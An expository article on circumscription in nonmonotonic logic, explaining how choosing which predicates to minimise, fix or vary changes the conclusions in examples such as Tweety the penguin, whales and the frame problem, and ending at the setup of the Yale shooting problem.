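# How circumscription's conclusions depend on which predicates are minimised, fixed or allowed to vary

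## What circumscription does, and the three roles a predicate can have

Circumscription is a method in mathematical logic for drawing conclusions from incomplete information. It assumes that certain properties, usually ones that mark exceptions, apply to as few things as the known facts allow. The computer scientist John McCarthy devised it in the late 1970s so that programs could jump to conclusions as people routinely do. The user must choose which properties to minimise and what else may change in the process. Different choices can lead to different conclusions from the same facts.

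### The problem of endless exceptions

A program that plans journeys might use the rule that a rowboat will get people across a river. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) pointed out that such a rule leaves many conditions unstated, including that the oars and rowlocks must be there, be unbroken and fit each other. Writing in every qualification people had thought of would make the rule almost impossible to apply, and somebody would still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and returned to it in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) with the rule that birds fly, which fails for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet set in concrete.

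McCarthy's main illustration is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines posing it to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge but doesn't rule one out. If bridges are excluded, the person suggests a helicopter, and when told the intended solution, objects that the boat might leak. Adding premises one at a time will not end the objections, yet most people understand the puzzle at once.

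Assuming that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions rules out the bridge and the helicopter, but it also rules out the oars. McCarthy instead restated the common-sense rule to say that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then assumes that as few things as possible prevent it, and if no known fact implies a leak or a missing oar, the boat works. As McCarthy admitted, this requires a language that counts "somethings wrong with the boat" among the things that exist. The choice of what to minimise therefore matters even in this first illustration, because the reasoner can conclude that the boat can cross by minimising the obstacles to rowing, but not by minimising the objects in the world.

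McCarthy argued that calling a bridge improbable does not explain how people read the puzzle, because they settle on the ordinary reading before they have a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. He added that puzzlers assume by convention that the scene contains nothing else, whereas somebody who met six actual travellers on a riverbank should treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

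Doyle (1985) described the difficulty more generally in *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*. Many techniques in artificial intelligence save effort by discarding impossibilities, which is uncontroversial, but circumscription discards possibilities, so a reasoner needs some ground for ignoring one rather than another.

### Comparing models

A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation, such as Block or On. Its extension is the set of things it is true of or, for a relation, the set of pairs. A model of a theory is a complete way things could be that makes every axiom true. It specifies the domain (the objects that exist), what each name refers to, and the extension of every predicate. A theory with few axioms has many models.

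In ordinary logic, a sentence follows from a theory when it is true in all the theory's models. A new axiom can only remove models, so every old conclusion still follows. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Under circumscription, a sentence follows when it is true in all the models where the chosen predicates have minimal extensions. A new axiom may remove these models, and others that were not minimal before then take their place. A conclusion that held in the old minimal models can fail in the new ones, which is why this kind of reasoning is called nonmonotonic.

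Which models are minimal depends on how the user has sorted the predicates. A minimised predicate is one whose extension should be as small as the axioms allow. A varying predicate may take any extension if this helps to shrink the minimised ones. A fixed predicate is one on which two models must agree before anyone compares them. Given such a sorting, a model M is at or below a model M′ when

- M and M′ have the same domain, and names refer to the same things in both;
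- every fixed predicate has the same extension in M as in M′;
- the extension of every minimised predicate in M lies inside its extension in M′.

The extensions of the varying predicates can differ between M and M′ in any way. If at least one minimised predicate has a strictly smaller extension in M, then M is strictly below M′. A model is minimal when no model of the theory is strictly below it, and a sentence follows by circumscription when it is true in every minimal model.

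A single formula can express the same thing. Write A(P, Z) for the axioms, P for the minimised predicate and Z for the varying ones. In the notation that Amir, in *Interpolation Theorems for Nonmonotonic Reasoning Systems*, uses, the circumscription is

Circ[A; P; Z] = A(P, Z) ∧ ∀p ∀z (A(p, z) → ¬(p < P))

In words, the axioms are true of P and Z, and they are not true of any extensions p and z where p is strictly smaller than P. The abbreviation p < P means that everything in p is in P but not the other way round. With several minimised predicates, it means that each extension in p lies inside the corresponding one in P, and at least one is strictly smaller. The formula is second-order, so its quantifiers range over whole extensions as well as single objects. Fixing a predicate means only that it occurs in A without being quantified over, so it has the same extension in A(p, z) as in A(P,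 Z). Amir cites a 1985 theorem by the logician Vladimir Lifschitz that, for a finite set of axioms, the models of this formula are exactly the minimal models.

Minimal models do not always exist. For example, if a theory requires only that infinitely many things satisfy P, removing one of them from P still leaves infinitely many, so every model has a smaller one. This cannot happen in a finite domain, and all the examples below have finite domains.

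### Two examples with blocks

Suppose the axioms are that b1 and b2 are blocks, and we minimise Block. If there are three objects, b1, b2 and a table, the axioms allow two extensions for Block, {b1, b2} and {b1, b2, table}. Minimisation rules out the second because the first is a proper subset of it, so it follows that the table is not a block.

The formula gives the same result for a domain of any size. Try out as p the property of being identical to b1 or to b2. The axioms are true of p, and everything with this property is a block. Since p may not be strictly smaller than Block, the two must coincide:

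∀x (Block(x) ↔ x = b1 ∨ x = b2)

Nothing else is a block. If we add the axiom that the table is a block, this conclusion no longer follows. The table is still there when it isn't a block, because minimising Block restricts which things are blocks and doesn't change how many things exist.

Suppose we weaken the axioms to "b1 is a block or b2 is a block", and add that b1 and b2 are different objects. In a domain of just these two, Block can have the extension {b1}, {b2} or {b1, b2}. The last is not minimal, because it strictly contains the other two. Neither {b1} nor {b2} contains the other, so the models with these extensions are both minimal. Circumscription entails only what is true in both, so it follows that there is exactly one block and that it is b1 or b2, but not which. Doyle remarks that circumscription yields two minimal conceptions of what blocks are here, although its motivation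 might have led one to expect only one.

The result is still stronger than the axioms, which allow both objects to be blocks. Circumscription has turned an inclusive "or" into an exclusive one. This requires the axiom that b1 and b2 differ, which Perlis and Minker include in their version of the example in *Completeness Results for Circumscription*. Without it, b1 and b2 could name the same object, and then "b1 is a block" and "b2 is a block" would both be true.

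McCarthy credits Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes with a restriction that the "or" example depends on. A rival extension counts against the actual one only if the actual one contains it. Without that restriction, the rival {b1} would rule out b2 as a block, the rival {b2} would rule out b1, and the result would contradict the axiom. In a note of August 1982, *Minimizing Logical Expressions*, McCarthy compared the ordering with Pareto's notion of an optimum in economics, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Similarly, one cannot remove b1 from the extension {b1} without adding b2.

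### What "fixed" means

Fixing a predicate only limits which models are compared with each other, since two models are compared only if they give that predicate the same extension. The axioms usually leave this extension partly open, and fixing the predicate does not settle it. The word "fixed" can therefore mislead, because the predicate need not have a known extension, and it has no earlier extension to keep from before the minimisation.

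Perlis and Minker illustrate this with an example in which things are dead exactly when they are not living. a is living, b is dead, c is a kangaroo, and the three are distinct. The aim is to have as few dead things as possible. If these are the only objects, the only open question is whether the kangaroo is dead. Either the dead are {b} and the living are {a, c}, or the dead are {b, c} and the living are {a}.

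If Dead is minimised while Living is fixed, neither of the two models is below the other, because they disagree about Living. Both are therefore minimal, and it does not follow that the kangaroo is alive or that it is dead. With these roles, no model of the axioms can be strictly below another, because models that agree on Living must also agree on Dead, so the minimisation has no effect. If Living is allowed to vary instead, the model with one dead individual is strictly below the model with two, so it follows that the kangaroo is alive.

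Fixing a predicate is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the axioms are that a block on another is above it, and that whatever is above a thing is also above everything that thing is above, and suppose we minimise Above with On fixed. If a is on b, b is on c, and no other block is on another, then a is above b and c, b is above c, and nothing else is above anything. If no block is on any other, nothing is above anything. Both arrangements are allowed, because models that differ on On are not compared, and in each of them Above holds only where a chain of blocks leads from the upper one to the lower. If On could vary, the arrangement with no stacked blocks would be preferred to all the others, because Above is empty there. Circumscription would then imply that no block is on any other, simply because the axioms don't mention a stack.

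In a finite domain, every model has a minimal model at or below it that agrees with it on the fixed predicates. Minimisation therefore preserves every arrangement of the fixed predicates that the axioms permit. This means circumscription adds no conclusions about the fixed predicates alone, though it can add conclusions about how the other predicates depend on them.

### Where the three roles came from

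In McCarthy's 1980 paper, one model counted as smaller than another only if all predicates apart from the minimised one had the same extension in both. In present terms, all the other predicates were fixed, so the question about the kangaroo would have remained undecided.

In the note of August 1982, McCarthy already distinguishes the expression to minimise from the parameters, which stay fixed, and the variables, whose values one chooses to reach the minimum. In a draft of October 1983, *AI Applications of Circumscription*, he proposed minimising a single predicate, "ab", for "abnormal", and treating all other predicates and functions as variables. By July 1984, in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, he had changed "all other" to "certain other". This small change has large consequences because anyone using circumscription must now specify which predicates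 and functions vary.

The same draft compares circumscription with minimisation in calculus. Suppose we want to design the cheapest tin for a given volume (the tin is not McCarthy's example). Cost is the quantity to minimise, height and radius are variables, and volume is a parameter. The volume can take different values, but each tin is compared only with tins of equal volume, and the cheapest design depends on that volume. Fixed predicates are parameters in this sense. McCarthy also complained that some authors had assumed nonmonotonic reasoning gives every predicate its smallest extension, and had then proved theorems about its limits. He thought these theorems were irrelevant because their premises were too narrow.

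McCarthy called the new version, published in 1986, formula circumscription because it can minimise any formula, not just a single predicate. But its added power comes from letting other predicates vary. Being able to minimise a formula matters less because, as Perlis and Minker explain, following McCarthy, one can always introduce a new predicate equivalent to the formula and minimise that.

This left the practical problem of how a program would determine what to minimise and what to vary. McCarthy (1985) raised the problem without claiming to have solved it. Building the answer into the program went against his aim of stating knowledge in sentences that any program could use, but an instruction to minimise something is not an ordinary sentence about birds or boats. His "somewhat unsatisfactory" idea was a separate "policy" database with a list of the varying predicates. Someone would have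 to extend the list for every new kind of thing.

Lifschitz gave the scheme its now standard form, with minimised, varying and fixed predicates, and made "policy" a technical term. *Circumscriptive Theories* (Lifschitz 1988) defines a circumscription policy as a specification of which predicates to minimise, which predicates and functions may vary, and what priorities hold among the minimised predicates. A priority settles which of two predicates to shrink first when shrinking one would enlarge the other. Lifschitz insisted that each application requires its own policy, and proposed a formalism that expresses the policy as axioms, stored alongside the axioms about the world. This makes the policy explicit and lets a program reason with it, but someone still has to write the policy.

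A policy can assign roles only to predicates that the language already contains. McCarthy observed in 1980 that one can describe the same arrangement of blocks by what is on what, by what is above what, or by heights and horizontal positions, and that circumscription gives different results for the different descriptions. He compared the choice to that of a coordinate system in physics or geography. However, changing coordinates does not alter the distance between two towns, while changing the vocabulary can alter what circumscription concludes about facts that were not given. The axioms determine neither the policy nor the vocabulary, so the choice of both seems to depend on a prior opinion about which conclusions should follow.

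## How conclusions change when a predicate changes role

The effect of each role is easiest to see in a theory with so few models that one can list them all. Take these axioms:

- every bird that is not Ab flies;
- every penguin is a bird and does not fly;
- Tweety is a bird.

Ab is an abnormality predicate, which marks exceptions to the default rule that birds fly. Suppose that Tweety is the only object in the domain. Penguin, Flies and Ab are then each true of Tweety (1) or false of it (0), which makes eight combinations. The axioms exclude the two in which a penguin flies and the two in which a bird neither flies nor is Ab. Four models remain, written as (Penguin, Flies, Ab):

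- (1,0,1): Tweety is a penguin, so it is abnormal and does not fly;
- (0,1,0): Tweety is an ordinary flying bird;
- (0,1,1): Tweety flies but counts as abnormal all the same;
- (0,0,1): Tweety is not a penguin and does not fly for some other reason.

Tweety flies in two of these models and not in the other two, so ordinary logic leaves the question open.

### Four policies for Tweety

The table shows which models remain under four policies. It omits Bird because Tweety is a bird in every model, so the role of Bird makes no difference here.

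| Minimised | Fixed | Varying | Surviving models | What follows about Tweety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ab | Penguin, Flies | none | (1,0,1), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | nothing about flight |
| Ab | Penguin | Flies | (1,0,1), (0,1,0) | it flies unless it is a penguin |
| Ab | none | Flies, Penguin | (0,1,0) | it flies and is not a penguin |
| Flies | Penguin | Ab | (1,0,1), (0,0,1) | it does not fly |

If Penguin and Flies are both fixed, the only two models that agree on both are (0,1,0) and (0,1,1). Minimisation removes (0,1,1), where nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, and keeps the other models. It follows only that Tweety is abnormal exactly if it does not fly.

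Letting Flies vary makes (0,0,1) comparable with (0,1,0), which lies strictly below it, so a bird that stays on the ground for no stated reason is no longer possible. The penguin remains possible because no model that agrees with (1,0,1) about Penguin has a smaller Ab. The abnormal things are now exactly the penguins, which is more informative than saying that they are the birds that don't fly. *ABD* (2026), a benchmark on exceptions to defaults in small finite worlds, requires informative answers of this kind. Its prompts ask for a formula that picks out the abnormal objects, and in one problem the formula may use P, Q and R but not Ab or S. Since S appears in the conclusion of the default, the formula can't simply describe the abnormal objects as the ones that break the rule.

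When Penguin varies too, any two of the four models are comparable, and only (0,1,0) contains no abnormality. It follows that Tweety flies, as one would hope, but also that Tweety is not a penguin and, since the domain contains nothing else, that there are no penguins.

The policy in the bottom row assumes that nothing flies unless the axioms require it. Because Ab can vary, the axioms can always be satisfied by making a bird abnormal instead of having it fly, so Tweety does not fly. The same three axioms give opposite answers under different policies, and they provide no basis for choosing between those policies.

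If we add that Tweety is a penguin, only (1,0,1) is left and all four policies give the same conclusions. If we add that it is not a penguin, both policies that minimise Ab and let Flies vary imply that it flies. Fixing Flies still leaves open whether it flies, and minimising Flies still implies that it does not.

### Keeping the exceptions or abolishing them

The default rule is meant to supply conclusions about flight, so Flies has to vary while Ab is minimised. It is harder to decide whether Penguin should be fixed or allowed to vary. If it is fixed, the default doesn't let us conclude that Tweety flies unless we add the premise that Tweety is not a penguin. This is a small requirement when there is only one exceptional class. But if ostriches, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete each have their own fixed predicate, the reasoner has to rule out every class in turn, which brings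 back the qualification problem.

If Penguin varies, the default applies immediately, but the only penguins are those the axioms require. Suppose there are two birds, Tweety and Robin, and we add only that at least one bird is a penguin. If Penguin varies, we can conclude that exactly one is a penguin and the other flies, but not which is which. If Penguin is fixed, both might be penguins.

*The Complexity of Circumscription in Description Logic* (Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter, 2009) gives a similar example. (Description logics are restricted forms of first-order logic.) By default, mammals live on land. Whales are mammals that do not, and Flipper is a mammal but not a whale. If the abnormality predicate is minimised and every other predicate is fixed, it does not follow that Flipper lives on land, because minimisation adds no conclusions about fixed predicates alone.

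They then let Land and the relation habitat vary and keep Mammal and Whale fixed. The abnormal mammals are now exactly the whales, so Flipper lives on land. Land has to vary along with habitat because some models contain no land, and there a mammal could not live on it however freely habitat varied. (Flipper was a dolphin on television, which is a reminder that a default is only as good as its list of exceptions.)

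Finally, Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter let Whale vary, and it follows that there are no whales. If an axiom says that Moby Dick is a whale, there is exactly one. If further axioms say that Moby Dick is male and that every whale has a mother who is a whale and not male, there are exactly two. The second whale is Moby Dick's mother and also her own mother, which the axioms do not forbid. They conclude that the right mix of fixed and varying predicates depends on the application, and they leave the choice to the user.

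In their medical example, human hearts are normally on the left, but in people with situs inversus the heart is on the right. If the class of people with the condition is allowed to vary, nobody has it unless the axioms imply that someone does. If one axiom is that John has a friend with the condition, then exactly one person has it, and in some models that person is John himself. Letting the class vary is reasonable for a register meant to be complete, but not for a hospital that admits new patients.

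*Defeasible Inclusions in Low-Complexity DLs* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2011) gives an example about computer security. Users normally have no access to a file, staff are users who normally have access, blacklisted staff never have access, and John is a member of staff. If all predicates vary, John gets access because minimisation rules out his being blacklisted. It also follows that nobody is blacklisted and that John is the only member of staff. If the classes of people are fixed, John is still blacklisted in some minimal models, so it does not follow that he gets access until somebody states that he is not on the blacklist. An administrator would presumably want the fixed version, but would then have to keep a complete blacklist.

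McCarthy had met this problem in 1984. His axioms began with the default that things do not fly, to which every bird is an exception, so letting Bird and all the species vary led to the conclusion that there are no birds. He therefore let only Ab and Flies vary, arguing that in ordinary situations people settle what is a bird before they ask what flies. He noticed that the problem disappears when the axioms name individuals. If they name a canary, Tweety, and an ostrich, Joe, it follows that Tweety flies and Joe does not, even if every predicate varies. He also suggested letting only the ostriches present in the situation vary, so that an axiom that ostriches exist somewhere would do no harm.

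The class that the default is about can also be minimised. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988), in *Compiling Circumscriptive Theories into Logic Programs*, minimise Ab, Bird and Penguin and let Flies vary. Given that Tweety is a bird, Opus is a penguin and Joe does not fly, their theory implies that Tweety flies, Opus is abnormal and Joe is not a bird. If Bird were fixed, Joe could also be an abnormal bird. In a footnote to a simpler version of the example, they call fixing Bird another reasonable policy.

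### One abnormality predicate or several

Suppose we add a second default, that birds that are not Ab have feathers, and that Tweety is a penguin. Tweety does not fly, so it must be Ab, and the default about feathers does not apply to it. Once Tweety is Ab, further exceptions for it do not enlarge Ab, so a model in which Tweety has feathers and one in which it has none have the same extension for Ab, and both are minimal.

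With separate abnormality predicates, say Ab-flight and Ab-feathers, Tweety must be in Ab-flight but need not be in Ab-feathers. Minimising both predicates keeps Tweety out of Ab-feathers, so it follows that Tweety has feathers.

McCarthy got the same effect with a single predicate by applying it to aspects of a thing rather than to the thing itself. Tweety's first aspect may be abnormal while its sixth is not. The aspects become additional objects in the domain, and he admitted that these abstract entities were unintuitive and "somewhat a blemish on the theory". More axioms are also needed to ensure that no two aspects are the same object and that different birds have different aspects. The plain version he gives has six such axioms for three aspects, and the same scheme would need 55 for ten.

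Giving each default its own aspect is not always better. In an example McCarthy took from the logician Raymond Reiter, people normally live in the same city as their wife and in the same city as their employer. A's wife lives in Vancouver and A's employer is in Toronto. If each default has its own aspect, A must be abnormal in at least one of them, and minimisation keeps A normal in the other, so A lives in Vancouver or Toronto. McCarthy was not entirely satisfied with this, because somebody who breaks one of the rules is more likely than other people to break both. If the two defaults share an aspect, A is abnormal in that aspect and nothing follows about where A lives.

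Using separate abnormality predicates therefore amounts to assuming that one exception is no evidence for another, and using a shared predicate to assuming that exceptions occur together. The first assumption is plausible for a bird's flight and feathers, but less so for a man whose spouse and job are in different cities.

### Priorities among exceptions

Shrinking one abnormality predicate can enlarge another. This happens if we weaken the axiom about penguins to say that they normally do not fly. We can call the exceptions to this rule Ab₂ and the exceptions to the rule that birds fly Ab₁. If Tweety is a penguin, it must be in Ab₂ if it flies and in Ab₁ if it does not. Minimising both predicates with equal weight leaves one model of each kind, so nothing follows about whether Tweety flies.

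Giving one abnormality predicate priority over the other determines whether Tweety the penguin flies. If Ab₂ has priority, a model with a smaller extension for Ab₂ is preferred whatever its extension for Ab₁, and models are compared on Ab₁ only if they have the same extension for Ab₂. Tweety is then not in Ab₂ and does not fly. If Ab₁ has priority instead, Tweety flies.

A priority is shorthand for a combination of roles. Yuan and Wang, in *On Reducing Parallel Circumscription*, quote a theorem that Lifschitz proved in 1985. For two levels of priority it reads

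Circ[A; P₁ > P₂; Z] = Circ[A; P₁; P₂, Z] ∧ Circ[A; P₂; Z]

The first circumscription on the right minimises P₁, the predicate with higher priority, and lets P₂ vary. The second minimises P₂ and keeps P₁ fixed. If P₁ is Ab₂, the first leaves only the model in which Tweety does not fly. The second leaves two models, one with Tweety in Ab₂ and one with Tweety outside it, because it does not compare models with different extensions of Ab₂. Only the model in which Tweety does not fly satisfies both circumscriptions.

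The priority in this example seems right because penguins are a kind of bird, and information about a narrower class should override information about a wider one. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro's system derives this part of the policy from the strict axioms. A default about one class takes priority over a default about another if those axioms imply that the first class lies inside the second and not the other way round. In the security example, staff are users, so the rule for staff overrides the rule for users without anyone having to specify the priority.

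It doesn't help when neither class contains the other. In another of Reiter's examples, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon is both. McCarthy found that circumscription avoids a contradiction here but, like ordinary logic, leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist. It also doesn't help in the Yale shooting problem, a puzzle about whether a loaded gun stays loaded, where two defaults of the same kind compete at different times.

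One can also replace the whole ordering. Doherty and Szałas (2008), in *Reasoning with Qualitative Preferences and Cardinalities using Generalized Circumscription*, let the user define what makes one extension better than another, and note that the choice of varying relations adds "another degree of freedom". One alternative is to compare extensions by the number of objects they contain. Suppose either b1 is abnormal or b2 and b3 both are. Comparing by inclusion leaves both {b1} and {b2, b3}, because neither contains the other, while counting leaves only {b1}. The scoring in *ABD* counts abnormal objects, so it can rank one explanation above another where circumscription would not.

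### Trading one role for another

Fixing a predicate has the same effect as minimising both it and a new predicate defined as its negation. Johan de Kleer and Kurt Konolige published this construction in 1989, and *Complexity of Nested Circumscription and Nested Abnormality Theories* restates it for propositional logic. For every fixed letter q, the construction adds a new letter q′ with the axiom that q′ holds exactly if q does not, and minimises both. Ignoring the new letters, the result is equivalent to the original circumscription.

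This is because anything removed from the extension of q is added to that of q′. One model can be at or below another only if its extensions of q and q′ are both subsets of the other's, which is possible only if they are equal. So only models that agree on q can be compared, as when q is fixed.

We can check this on the second row of the table, where Ab is minimised, Flies varies and Penguin is fixed. We introduce NonPenguin for the things that are not penguins, and minimise Ab, Penguin and NonPenguin. The model (1,0,1) has the smaller extension for NonPenguin, and (0,1,0) has the smaller ones for Penguin and Ab, so neither is below the other. The model (0,1,0) is still below (0,1,1) and (0,0,1), so the minimal models are (1,0,1) and (0,1,0), as before.

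If we minimise Ab and Penguin without introducing NonPenguin, only (0,1,0) remains, and Tweety flies. Whether Tweety flies can therefore depend on whether we add and minimise a predicate for non-penguins, even though adding it states no new fact about birds. The same effect occurs when one recodes the primitive predicates of a theory.

*Computing with Logic as Operator Elimination* (2011) describes a program, ToyElim, whose notation builds in this equivalence. The user lists an atom with a plus sign to minimise it or a minus sign to maximise it. Listing it with both signs fixes it, because it is then minimised and maximised at once. Atoms that are not listed vary.

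Varying predicates can be removed too, though less neatly. Yuan and Wang quote another of Lifschitz's theorems from 1985:

Circ[A(P, Z); P; Z] = A(P, Z) ∧ Circ[∃z A(P, z); P]

The formula ∃z A(P, z) is true when some choice of extensions for the varying predicates satisfies the axioms. For Tweety, this means that Flies can take a value consistent with the given values of Penguin and Ab. This excludes only a penguin that is not Ab, because the axioms would require it both to fly and not to fly. The remaining combinations of (Penguin, Ab) are (1,1), (0,0) and (0,1). Minimising Ab with Penguin fixed removes (0,1). Restoring the original axioms then determines Flies in each case, and the result, in the order (Penguin, Flies, Ab), is again (1,0,1) and (0,1,0).

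Here a simple axiom, "every penguin is Ab", can replace the quantifier over extensions. Combining the rule that normal birds fly with the rule that penguins do not eliminates Flies and yields this axiom. Yuan and Wang show that repeating such steps removes all the varying predicates from theories that meet a condition on how these predicates depend on one another. In other theories, the steps may never remove them.

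Cadoli, Eiter and Gottlob (1992) present a different approach in *An Efficient Method for Eliminating Varying Predicates from a Circumscription*. According to *Computing Circumscriptive Databases by Integer Programming*, they convert the question of whether a formula follows from a circumscription with varying and fixed predicates into a question about another circumscription that has neither.

Varying predicates are not dispensable, because the translations that remove them change the axioms or the question. If one keeps the axioms and only forbids predicates to vary, the defaults stop working. David Etherington, Robert Mercer and Raymond Reiter pointed out such limits in 1985, and *Computing Circumscriptive Databases by Integer Programming* calls the lack of varying predicates a serious drawback for common-sense reasoning.

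A short argument shows why, at least for finite domains. Suppose that P is minimised, everything else is fixed, and the axioms do not imply that a is P. Then a is outside P in some model. A minimal model at or below that one has an extension for P that is no larger, so a is outside P there too. Minimisation therefore never yields a new conclusion of the form "a is P", or one about the fixed predicates alone. This means it cannot yield "Tweety flies" as a new conclusion, whether Flies is fixed or minimised.

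Minimising Penguin, Flies and Ab together does not settle whether Tweety flies either, because (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are both minimal. In both models Tweety is not a penguin, but it flies in the first, which enlarges Flies, and does not fly in the second, which enlarges Ab.

### What the choice costs in computation

A theory and a policy may determine whether a conclusion follows, but no program can work this out in every case, because full first-order logic is undecidable even without circumscription. Research on the computational complexity of circumscription has therefore concentrated on description logics and other decidable fragments, where one can measure how much complexity is added by minimising, fixing or varying a predicate. The main distinction in this work is between unary predicates, which classify single objects (Whale), and binary predicates, which relate pairs (habitat).

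Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter proved that several expressive description logics stay decidable if only unary predicates are minimised or fixed and all binary ones vary. Deciding whether a class can have members is then complete for the class NExp^NP. Roughly, a program may have to guess an exponentially large model and then use a solver for NP problems, for example to find a smaller model that would rule out the first. A constant limit on the number of minimised and fixed predicates lowers the complexity somewhat, to NP^NExp.

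Reasoning is much harder when binary predicates are fixed or minimised. Fixing just one makes reasoning highly undecidable, even with no general axioms and no minimised binary predicates. If binary predicates are minimised but none are fixed, reasoning in some of these logics is decidable without general axioms and undecidable with them. A fixed binary predicate cannot be replaced here by minimising both it and a predicate for its complement, because standard description logics cannot state that one relation is the complement of another.

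These results mean that no general reasoning procedure exists for the kind of policy used in the version of the whale example that fixes habitat. Anyone building a system on a decidable description logic therefore has to let habitat vary, even if this doesn't suit the subject.

*Querying Circumscribed Description Logic Knowledge Bases* (Lutz, Manière and Nolte, 2023) showed that database-style queries remain decidable under circumscription if binary predicates vary. When the axioms and the query stay the same and only the data grow, circumscription raises the complexity in an expressive logic from coNP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete, the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. Minimising a single predicate, with none fixed, is enough to cause this increase.

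They also describe minimisation as a soft way to declare a list complete. Suppose a database lists Greenpeace and WWF as nonprofit corporations, neither of them rich, and the axioms require at least one rich nonprofit corporation to exist. Declaring the list complete would produce a contradiction, whereas minimising the class of nonprofit corporations implies that the list is missing an entry.

In *Adding Circumscription to Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic*, Lutz and Manière (2024) extended the rule about unary predicates to larger fragments and found that complexity rises much more in some than in others. For sentences with at most two variables, it rises from coNExp to coNExp^NP. For the guarded fragment, where every quantifier ranges only over objects linked by some stated relation, it rises from doubly exponential time to Tower, a class for which no fixed number of nested exponentials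 bounds the running time.

Minimising every predicate is the simplest policy and is attractive in simple cases, but it can make reasoning undecidable. In *Minimal Model Reasoning in Description Logics*, Di Stefano, Manière and colleagues (2025) give the example of a database that lists Norway, Sweden and Denmark both as Scandinavian countries and as members of NATO. If everything is minimised, it follows that all Scandinavian countries are in NATO. They also prove that it is undecidable whether a class has a member in some minimal model, even in EL, a description logic so weak that its basic reasoning tasks normally take only polynomial time. Minimising everything includes minimising the binary predicates, and they use chains of these to build grids that encode an undecidable tiling puzzle. Restrictions on circular dependencies between predicates make the problem decidable again.

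*Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics Extended Version* (2026) contrasts circumscription with requiring certain predicates to have finite extensions. A minimised predicate can still be infinite if the axioms require it.

### Policies inside the theory

A program also needs access to a record of the policy. McCarthy's sample entry for a policy database lists Ab, Flies, Bird, Ostrich and Penguin as varying. He had argued a few paragraphs earlier that this leaves no ostriches or penguins unless the axioms require some. If the inventor of circumscription could make this mistake, others will too, and the mistake does not produce a contradiction that would reveal it.

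Under Lifschitz's proposal in *Circumscriptive Theories*, the statement that Flies may vary would be an axiom, like the statement that penguins do not fly. In logic programs, which compute answers from rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", the policy is instead implicit in how the rules are written. Gelfond and Lifschitz point out that such programs minimise every predicate and that the form of a rule sets the priorities. "A bird that is not Ab flies" and "a bird that does not fly is Ab" are equivalent in ordinary logic, so circumscription treats them alike, but they differ as program rules. A predicate that a rule negates in its conditions is minimised before the one in its conclusion, so the program answers that Tweety flies under the first rule and that Tweety does not fly under the second. The second rule therefore gives the same answer about flight as the bottom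 row of the table, even if its author meant it only as a rewording of the first.

Answer set programming, a later form of logic programming, lets the programmer state part of the policy by dividing predicates into intensional and extensional. The program's rules define the intensional predicates, which hold only where the rules support them. Extensional predicates get their values from outside the rules, though the rules may constrain them, so they behave much like fixed predicates.

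In *Splitting Answer Set Programs with respect to Intensionality Statements*, Fandinno and Lierler (2023) let a predicate be intensional for some arguments and extensional for others. An intensionality statement sets the condition under which each predicate is intensional. Suppose the only rule is that p(x,1) implies p(x,2), where x is 1 or 2. If p is intensional everywhere, no instance of it can be derived, so the only solution is the empty one. If p is intensional only when its second argument is 2, then p(1,1) and p(2,1) may each be true or false and the rule determines the rest, which gives four solutions. McCarthy likewise assigned a role to part of a predicate in his idea of varying only the ostriches that are present.

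Fandinno and Lierler's main example concerns blocks that stay where they are unless something moves them. The predicate on(B, L, T) means that block B is at location L at time T. They make on intensional except when T is 0. After time 0, the rules determine a block's location from its previous location and what moved it. At time 0 there is no previous location, so if on were intensional there too, it would follow that no block starts out anywhere.

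## Predicting change: which fluents persist and what may vary

The default that blocks stay where they are unless something moves them is one case of the law of inertia. This law is the default assumption that a fluent, a property of a situation that can change over time, such as "the gun is loaded", keeps its value unless something changes it. A very simple example published in 1986 showed that using circumscription to minimise changes does not work as expected for this default. The intention was that whatever the axioms do not force to change should stay as it was. The repairs that followed differ mainly in what is minimised and what is allowed to vary.

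### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. To predict the result of an action, a reasoner has to know what the action leaves alone as well as what it changes, and ordinary logic requires explicit axioms for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two axioms, that painting an object gives it the new colour and that moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose an object is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

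Frame axioms state which properties an action does not change, for example that moving an object does not change its colour, or that painting it does not change its position. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms, or nearly 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties. Frame axioms are also too strict because they allow no exceptions. Moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, which in ordinary logic would contradict the axiom about moving.

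McCarthy proposed to replace them all with a single default. In the situation calculus, the notation he had developed with Hayes, holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, and result(e, s) is the situation that follows if event e happens in s. The default is

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

Here *Ab*(f, e, s) marks an exception, where something about e in s stops f from being true. McCarthy minimised *Ab*. The predicate *holds* has to vary, for the same reason *Flies* had to vary in the Tweety example.

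McCarthy applied the default to blocks that an agent can move and paint. He hoped that in every minimal model, moving one block would leave all the colours and the other blocks' positions unchanged. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that this was wrong, and that the counterexample that made the problem widely known was much simpler than the blocks world.

### The Yale shooting problem

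Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, considered a gun and a person, whom later papers call Fred. Their axioms are the default above and the following:

- Fred is alive in the initial situation, S0;
- after anyone loads the gun, it is loaded;
- if the gun is loaded, shooting it makes Fred dead and is an exception to his staying alive.

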